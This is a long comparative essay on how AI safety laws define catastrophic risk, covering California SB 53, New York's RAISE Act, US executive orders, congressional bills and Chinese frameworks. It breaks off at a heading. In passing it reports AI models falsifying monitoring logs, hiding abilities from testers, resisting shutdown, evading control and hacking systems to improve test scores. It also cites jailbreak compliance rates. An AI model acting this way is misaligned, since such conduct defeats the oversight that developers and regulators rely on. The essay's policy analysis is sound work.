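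The injury doesn't have to be serious. If a developer lost control of a model and somebody broke a wrist as a result, the developer would have to report it. But the injury must be bodily, so a user's depression wouldn't count.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has suffered harm. A developer would probably have to report a model that falsified its monitoring logs to hide attempts to copy itself. It might not have to report a model that lied about finishing a dull task, because the lie wouldn't obviously make a catastrophe more likely.

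The rule on access to a model's parameters gives much less warning. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of even its most capable model until the theft leads to a death or injury. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must report the theft itself within five days. SB 53's separate whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers theft leading to property damage and applies to foundation models below the compute threshold. These protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

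Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office's annual summaries are anonymous and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the public may learn that incidents happened but not which company was involved.

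### From 100 victims to 50

SB 53 followed a stricter 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It covered models that used 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then set up the expert group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's SB 53.

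The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a draft that differed from the final law in several ways:

| | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
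| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Unauthorised access to the model's parameters | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |

Halving the required number of victims made the law stricter, but the other changes in the table narrowed it and probably matter more. For example, the July draft would have covered a criminal who attacked a power grid with a model's help, if enough people were hurt.

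The committee did explain the high threshold, writing in July that it "creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured". It also relied on the expert group's advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do with older technology. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could guide them through making a new one. Marginal risk is a good reason for listing particular things that a model must do, but it doesn't explain why the law should count a disaster with 101 victims, or later 51, and leave out one with slightly fewer.

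The number had fallen from 100 to 50 by the version of 2 September, according to the California Legislature's analysis of that version, *SB 53* (2025), which gives no reason for the change. The assembly committee had to hear the bill again on 11 September because members had substantially amended it since July, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), written for that hearing, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. These include a rise in the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but not the lower number. The analysis repeats the committee's explanation of the definition with the new number, but leaves out the sentence about the most dire situations.

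Legislators may have lowered the number in exchange for narrower wording elsewhere, but the analyses don't confirm this. They also don't explain the $1 billion figure, which was already in the July draft.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally had its own definition, of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The bill also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an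 unreasonable risk of such harm.

Recklessness and gross negligence might have covered some deadly malfunctions that California's list of crimes leaves out. A plausible example is a model that keeps giving patients a drug despite clear signs that it is killing them, although recklessness is hard to apply to software.

Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The new definition lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 50, although the amendments narrowed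 most of the law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the identical companion to the bill that became law, matches California's law on the definition, the exclusions, the four kinds of incident and both company tests. The original RAISE Act used compute and training cost, with a cost threshold of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Replacing the cost test with a revenue test changed which companies the law covers. A start-up that spent $150 million of investors' money on one training run and had hardly any revenue would have met the cost test but isn't a large developer under the revenue test.

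New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and the period can begin as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This could matter when engineers suspect that a model has escaped their control but need two weeks to prove it. New York also requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles risk, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" the same topics.

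Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator for banks and insurers. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) says the amendments also add registration requirements. New York's law is weaker in other respects. MultiState reports that the law has no whistleblower protections, exempts academic research and covers only frontier models developed or operated in New York.

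Illinois's SB 315 also defines catastrophe by casualties and dollars. Its main addition is independent audits, which begin in 2028. California's committee had proposed annual audits for SB 53, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed them before the final vote. New York's final law doesn't require audits either. Both states instead require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

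Two California measures of September 2026 also deal with outside checks. SB 813 concerns independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 concerns AI auditors. SB 53 leaves the checking of a developer's claims largely to the developer. The two measures address who does that checking, but not how many victims make a catastrophe.

### Forty deaths at once, five hundred apart

Suppose a frontier model that runs the software of a chemical plant gets around its operator's controls and opens a valve, releasing gas that kills 40 people and injures nobody else. The accident's result falls below the threshold for a catastrophe. It would have been catastrophic by its result if it had also seriously injured 11 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

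But the definition covers what could foreseeably happen. If the plant usually has 200 people on site and the leak happened on a quiet Sunday, the developer may have faced a catastrophic risk even though only 40 people died. The developer would have to report the accident either way, because a loss of control caused a death.

It is less clear whether the developer must report an attack in which a terrorist makes the gas with expert help from the model and kills 40 people. Because nobody lost control of the model or stole its parameters, the developer must report the attack only if it was "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This could mean any harm from a risk that could have killed more than 50 people, or only harm on that scale. A cautious developer would report the attack, but one that wanted to avoid attention could argue that it was not required to.

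Suppose 500 people in different towns die over a year because a model gave them confident but wrong advice about their medicines. Each death is a separate incident with one victim, and the model did none of the things on the list. The risk isn't catastrophic under any of these conditions, and the developer probably has no critical safety incident to report. SB 53 adds to existing duties, so the families could still sue under other laws. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory would have to report each death once it learned that its model had contributed.

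The single-incident rule alone could exclude a different set of 500 deaths, in which a model escapes its developer's control and attacks ten hospitals, one a month, killing 50 patients each time. The statute doesn't define "incident". If each attack is a separate incident, none exceeds the 50-victim threshold. If the escape and everything after it form one incident, the total is ten times the threshold. The July draft had a higher threshold of 100, but it would most likely have covered the attacks because it would have counted them as one "course of conduct".

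### For and against fixed numbers

The best argument for putting numbers in a statute is certainty. Before it starts to train a model, a company can work out its planned training compute and look up last year's revenue, and it knows what scale of disaster its framework has to address. Officials can't stretch the definition to cover politically embarrassing matters, as critics of the EU's Digital Services Act fear they could under that law. Since California and New York use the same numbers, a developer can do one assessment for both.

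Clear rules also help companies that already take precautions. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because, without common disclosure rules, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

The definition sets a precise number, 50, but the words "foreseeable", "material", "meaningful" and "incident" leave room for interpretation. In a letter about an earlier wording, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the definition vague. It was particularly concerned about the inclusion of models that evade human control, which it thought too abstract without technical criteria. The final statute still doesn't define what counts as evading control.

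Critics could object that the cut-offs are arbitrary, since the legislative analyses don't derive 50 people or $1 billion from evidence about likely disasters. The dollar figure also doesn't rise with inflation. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, so the law would gradually cover smaller losses without anyone having decided that it should.

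This objection holds for almost any threshold, and it probably matters little here. No developer can design safeguards that stop an accident with 60 victims but permit one with 40. The precautions are the same, and the number mainly keeps companies from having to write about every small accident their models might cause.

The law's failure to cover accumulated harm is more serious. The assembly committee's analyses describe how dependence on a few models could expose health care and finance to the same flaw at once, and they list job losses and the concentration of the AI market among the risks. The definition includes none of these risks. Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" would cover the ten hospitals and make the law only slightly less certain for developers. It wouldn't cover the wrong advice about medicines. For that, a legislature would have to add malfunctions to the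 list and count deaths over a period, such as a year. It would also need a way to find out how many there were, because SB 53 doesn't currently require developers to report such deaths.

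## The US federal government: AI risk as a matter of national security

Congress hasn't passed a general law regulating AI, so presidents have set most federal policy on the most capable models by executive order. An order can take effect quickly, but the next president can quickly revoke it.

### The 2023 order

President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2023. It created the category of "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model with both ordinary and dangerous uses. A model belonged in the category if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It also counted if someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gave three examples of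 such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting security flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception

These examples closely resemble three of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess, and much of California's list of what a model must do to cause a catastrophe. The order also counted models with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing the dangerous capabilities, and the European Commission later took the same position.

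This definition depends on capabilities that a developer may discover only after training. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and it supplied temporary ones to apply until then. A company had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It had to give the government its training plans, its measures for protecting the model's parameters, and its safety test results. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

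The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, so it could have covered specialised models that the EU's rules miss. For example, the largest version of the protein model ESM3 used about ten times the compute set by the biological threshold. The American rule would not have covered the smallest version either.

The reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. They didn't require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months ago*).

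### Rules for the government's own AI

The 2023 order also led to rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the president, divided the AI that needed extra care into two categories, which it replaced with a single category in April 2025.

| | Safety-impacting AI (2024) | Rights-impacting AI (2024) | High-impact AI (2025) |
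|---|---|---|---|
| What it can affect | Life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, strategic assets | Civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities, access to government services | Rights, access to services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets |
| Example | Software that reads scans in a veterans' hospital | Software that decides benefit claims | Both |
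| Main duties | Impact assessment, testing, monitoring, human oversight | The same, plus checks for discrimination, notice to people it affects negatively, appeals, and a way to opt out where practicable | Impact assessment, testing, monitoring, human oversight, appeals |

(South Korea's "high-impact AI" covers private companies' products, whereas the American category covers only federal agencies' use of AI.)

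The single category is simpler because agencies no longer have to decide whether software that sets the order in which patients get treatment affects safety, rights or both. It also benefits patients, because the right to appeal, where appropriate, now extends to systems that used to count only as safety-impacting.

But the 2025 rules dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce discrimination, to tell people when AI has contributed to a decision against them, and to let them opt out. An appeal is much less useful to someone who doesn't know that software rejected her claim. Agencies still have to protect civil rights under other laws, but the AI rules give them fewer specific steps to follow. The 2025 rules also removed the environment from the definition.

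Both versions excluded AI in national-security systems. These rules therefore address individual harm more directly than any other part of federal AI policy, but they don't bind private hospitals or employers.

### From safety institutes to security institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.

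CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It prioritizes demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses and political influence. In a 2025 evaluation, the most secure of the tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. In doing so, it treated a chatbot's answers as a possible threat to the political order.

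Both institutes were already testing for weapons and cyber risks before they were renamed, so in that respect the new names exaggerate the change. The main change is in what governments expect them to leave out. For example, neither institute would now obviously study a model that treats job applicants unfairly, unless someone could connect the problem to security.

### The order of June 2026

Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. It begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", but it also sets up a government review of new models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run the review. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a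 classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".

A developer can ask the government whether its model passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, whom they choose together. All of this is voluntary, and according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order expressly rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit system.

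Testing capabilities directly can identify efficient models that a compute threshold would miss, but this benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered, although the 2023 order would have treated it as a serious risk.

O'Brien (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". He is partly right, since both orders try to give the government an early look at dangerous models. But the 2023 order required companies to report, and its thresholds were public.

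The government added another voluntary arrangement on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It isn't legally binding, though a company that ignored it would embarrass itself.

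### Three proposals and their triggers

Members of Congress and at least one developer want binding rules. Two House bills and a draft by Anthropic would each let the federal government stop a model, but under quite different conditions.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the second, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on the same day. Anthropic has shared its draft privately with members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it. The company limits listed for Anthropic in this table come from a framework Anthropic published in June.

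| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developed with computing worth more than $100 million | Very large models |
| Companies | All developers of such models, with more duties for larger ones | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
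| When the government can act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" exists | A "covered incident" has occurred | A foreseeable, near-term risk exists |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but no minimum for loss of control, concealment or interference with a shutdown | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
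| Who can stop the model | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

**The FRONTIER Act** takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws, but its list of qualifying model behavior also includes giving help with a "cyber weapon" that isn't publicly available. The bill could therefore cover a case where a criminal supervises a model-assisted attack on a power grid, which California's definition leaves out. The bill also requires developers to report the theft of a model's parameters, or a loss of control, even if no one has been hurt.

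Like the state laws, it still leaves out ordinary malfunctions, such as a faulty update that makes hospitals miscalculate doses and kills 200 patients.

The bill sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending must publish a safety framework and pay for annual audits. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending also need continuing assessment by an independent organisation that the government licenses. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay on the bill, estimates that about five companies are in this top tier. An earlier draft used only revenue, so a rich laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties. The current draft gives every developer above the compute threshold basic duties. However, a laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned nothing would still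 not need a safety framework, because the middle tier requires both revenue and spending.

For the top tier, the assessors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could be a very lenient test. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion disaster is an average loss of $5 million, and almost any successful product brings more benefit than that. How lenient the test is would depend largely on whether the assessors gave extra weight to rare disasters.

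The government's emergency power depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this refers to when the risk exists rather than when the harm would happen, so a risk of an attack five years from now is arguably present today. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore have more room to act than "imminent" suggests, although orders are subject to time limits. According to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. An order can restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

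A new under secretary for AI security could raise the compute and company thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the official to consider advances in efficiency, which usually mean less compute is needed to produce the same danger. If that happens, Congress would have to lower the compute threshold itself.

**The AI Kill Switch Act** values computing at the market price of American cloud services, so the amount of computing needed to reach its $100 million threshold would change with prices even if the Act were not amended. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour (an invented price), $100 million buys 40 million hours. Chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, would perform about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. If the price halved, the threshold in FLOP would double to about 1.1 × 10^26. The Secretary would also have to update the definitions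 of the covered companies and technology every year, considering national security and the burden on small businesses.

The bill covers any unintended conduct by an AI system that causes ten deaths, whatever form the conduct takes. It would cover the 200 hospital patients. It might also cover 500 separate deaths from a chatbot's wrong advice about medicines, because the bill doesn't expressly require a single event. But a company could argue that an "occurrence" means one event, and it would be hard to prove that the advice caused the deaths.

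Several kinds of incident count even if they cause no harm, such as a system concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. These definitions would give the government early warning, but they are broad enough to cover some fairly trivial behaviour by software agents. The Secretary's response must be proportionate and could range from suspending one account to shutting the system down. A company that defied an order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

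Shutting down a widely used system could cause systemic harm, because hospitals and payment firms might depend on it. The bill therefore requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the danger a shutdown poses to critical infrastructure and whether to require a switch to a backup or an earlier version. The other two proposals focus mainly on the harm a model might do to the public while it is running.

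Anthropic's draft sets the narrowest conditions for stopping a model. The risk must be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' summary of the draft doesn't list chemical or nuclear weapons. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

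Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an interest in making a shutdown difficult. Going to court also has a legitimate purpose, since an official could otherwise use a safety power to punish a company for political reasons. But it takes time, which matters if a model is already attacking other computers.

### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and the Senate majority is also short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in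 both parties for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

The two House bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants his bill passed by then, but on 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). He will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat in the next Congress, so he should be well placed to reintroduce it if it lapses.

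As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, a provision aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan released a new section-by-section summary of her version, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and keep stricter ones. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and the full text had not appeared by the end of November.

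The dispute over state law may be harder to settle than the definition of catastrophe. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and technology companies want a single set of rules. Lieu opposes any federal law that would stop states from going further. Anthropic's draft, still an early version in November, would also override some state laws.

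### For and against treating AI as a security matter

Some dangers are difficult to assess without secret information. A tester can't tell whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon without knowing which steps are hard, and governments classify that knowledge. Cyber agencies also know about unpatched flaws in important software. Publishing a test based on these flaws would help attackers, and developers could train their models on the answers.

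Speed is another advantage. Trump's June order gave the agencies 60 days, while the EU needed years to write its AI Act and then postponed much of it. The federal government also has powers that states lack. It runs the armed forces and intelligence services, controls exports and can negotiate with other countries. California can require a developer to report that someone has stolen a model and caused a death with it, but the state has no intelligence service to pursue the thief.

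Secrecy makes the government's decisions hard to check. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a classified process may let officials widen or narrow the review without telling or consulting the public. If a model fell just below the threshold, neither its developer nor a competitor could easily show whether that result was correct. Congress could reduce this problem by letting members with security clearance, or an independent panel, inspect the benchmark. Officials could also publish how many models they have reviewed without revealing the test questions.

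The FRONTIER Act relies more on public documents, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That is a serious omission because employees may be the only people who know what a model did in a test. Anthropic's draft does protect whistleblowers.

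Critics also fear that a focus on security leaves nobody responsible for everyday injuries. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws for nothing. The bill introduced in July addresses much of this criticism by expressly preserving generally applicable laws, rules on how people deploy and use AI, and state laws that protect minors.

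Defenders can add that other federal bodies already deal with many individual harms. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews software that reads medical scans, and an injured patient can sue. This works reasonably well for products with a stated medical purpose, but less well for a general chatbot that gives bad advice to someone in distress. A federal tester looking for cyberattack and pathogen risks would have no particular reason to notice such advice.

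## China: personal safety, social stability and state security in one scheme

China regulates AI through many separate instruments, most of which protect the individual, society and the state in the same provisions. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed on 4 November that China still has no single AI act, a day after an official of the state planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive law. The State Council, China's cabinet, had made a similar promise in May, but none of the 14 draft laws it planned to send to the legislature this year is about AI, according to National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

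Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* argues for writing separate rules for each industry before a general one, because industries' risks differ so much that separate rules suit them better, and because lawmakers can learn from those rules.

China also has no compute threshold for systemic risk like the EU's, and none of the rules below classifies a model by its training compute. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* describes an official proposal to register AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but gives no number.

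### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The broadest classification is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The committee published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 a year later, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, compared it on state television to a ruler that regulators can use to measure what a company does (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

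TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes of risk from version 2.0:

- Inherent risks come from the technology. They include false statements, biased algorithms and models that get around their safeguards.
- Application risks come from how people use it, as when a surgical robot injures a patient or an AI agent attacks a network.
- Secondary risks are effects on society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

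These classes group risks by their cause rather than by who suffers the harm, so each one includes dangers to both people and the state. The inherent risks, for example, include both wrong medical diagnoses and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software.

The framework uses the word "systemic" in its passage on robots. When many machines work together in a warehouse or in road traffic, one machine's failure can spread to the others and become a systemic risk. This is similar to contagion in finance, and it can happen even when the machines aren't advanced.

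Version 2.0 also introduced grades. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) presents them as part of an effort to balance innovation with governance, and the idea is to match the precautions to the risk. The grade depends on three criteria, which version 3.0 keeps:

| Criterion | Invented system with a low risk | Invented system with a high risk |
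|---|---|---|
| Use | Recommends films | Operates switches on a power grid |
| Level of intelligence | Displays readings for an engineer | Plans and carries out repairs by itself |
| Scale of use | One substation | Every province |

The Chinese framework combines use, capability and reach in one grade, while the EU considers them mostly in separate parts of its law. A model with limited capability but hundreds of millions of users could therefore get a high grade in China, although it would probably not meet the EU's definition of systemic risk.

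SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The top four appear to share their Chinese names with the levels that China uses for accidents and disasters. For workplace accidents, a 2007 regulation attaches numbers to these levels:

| Level | Deaths in a workplace accident |
|---|---|
| Moderate | Fewer than 3 |
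| Considerable | 3 to 9 |
| Major | 10 to 29 |
| Extremely serious | 30 or more |

Serious injuries or direct financial losses can also put an accident in a higher level. These numbers classify past accidents and don't determine an AI system's grade, but they give an idea of what the words mean to a Chinese official. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), reports that version 3.0 combines the five grades with detailed rules for each industry. The line between a considerable and a major risk could therefore differ between hospitals and power companies.

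Version 3.0 covers AI agents in much more depth. It describes models that did not shut down when told to, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. Some binding rules on agents may follow. A May 2026 government policy provides for mandatory standards, filing and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as health care, and leaves low-risk sectors to regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* adds that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, and that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

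### Generative AI and the capacity to mobilise people

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been binding since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. They do not cover a bank that uses a model only internally, even if the model affects many loan applicants.

Providers have extra duties if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older internet rules, and under a 2018 regulation it covers forums, chat rooms, live streams and similar services, and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilise people to act. The same phrase triggers duties under the rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

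This test doesn't depend on physical danger or a minimum number of users. A chatbot that a few thousand people use to discuss the news could well meet it. Software that reads chest scans for hospitals can make fatal mistakes, but it almost certainly doesn't meet the test.

A provider that meets the test must file its algorithm with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. In the filing, the provider describes the algorithm's type and field of use and submits a self-assessment. In practice, developers of large models must go through a filing process before they can offer their products to the public.

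Article 4 of the measures, which applies to providers and users, prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. It also requires steps against discrimination and forbids endangering other people's physical or mental health.

A national standard turns this article into something that companies can test. It has applied since 1 November 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare for the security assessment. Its list has 31 risks in five groups:

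| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright or trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, loss of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate answers in medical information or counselling |

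Harm to a person's health is one of the 31 items, though the last group also matters to patients. The list doesn't include help with building weapons as a separate risk.

TC260 had published an earlier version of the requirements as a technical document in February 2024. It required at least 50 test questions on each risk in the first two groups, but only 20 on each of the others. A model passed if at least 90% of its answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions were acceptable. If a company's question bank had 2,000 questions, 40 of them about harm to health, about 20 of those would come up in the test. The model could get all of them wrong and still score 98%. The same was true of separatism or any other single risk, because the score covered all the risks together. A separate test, in which the model had to refuse at least 95% of certain questions, partly made up for this.

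### Chatbots that imitate people

China's rules on human-like AI deal much more directly with harm to individuals. The CAC and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services, such as companion apps, that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to have continuing emotional interaction with the public. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), Han Kun identifies the main risk behind the rules as "anthropomorphic inducement", roughly a machine's ability to influence people by seeming human.

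Several duties protect the individual user. Article 13 requires a provider to promptly identify safety risks that users face and take emergency measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also describes measures against addiction and stronger protection for minors and elderly people.

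The CAC's draft of December 2025, which Huanqiu reprinted, described such duties in more detail. It required a person to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm. After two hours of continuous use, the service had to remind the user to take a break. Minors needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

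None of these duties depended on how many users a service had, so the provider of a companion app too small to fall under the EU's stricter rules would still have had to respond to a single user in danger.

In the draft, user numbers mattered only for the security assessment. A provider needed one when it launched a human-like service, made major changes with new technology, reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or created a possible risk to national security, the public interest or people's rights. Because launching a service already required an assessment, the user thresholds would mainly have made a growing company check its service again. The final rules also require safety assessments.

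In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang criticise the final rules for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion, apparently age, to decide who is vulnerable. They would add mental condition, which seems sensible because a severely depressed man of 35 may be in more danger than a healthy woman of 70. They would also separate the duties of direct and indirect providers and require a risk assessment in advance.

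Under the definition, a general assistant that someone talks to every night about his divorce may also fail to count as a service for continuing emotional interaction, even if he depends on it as much as he would on a companion app.

### The Cybersecurity Law and emergency planning

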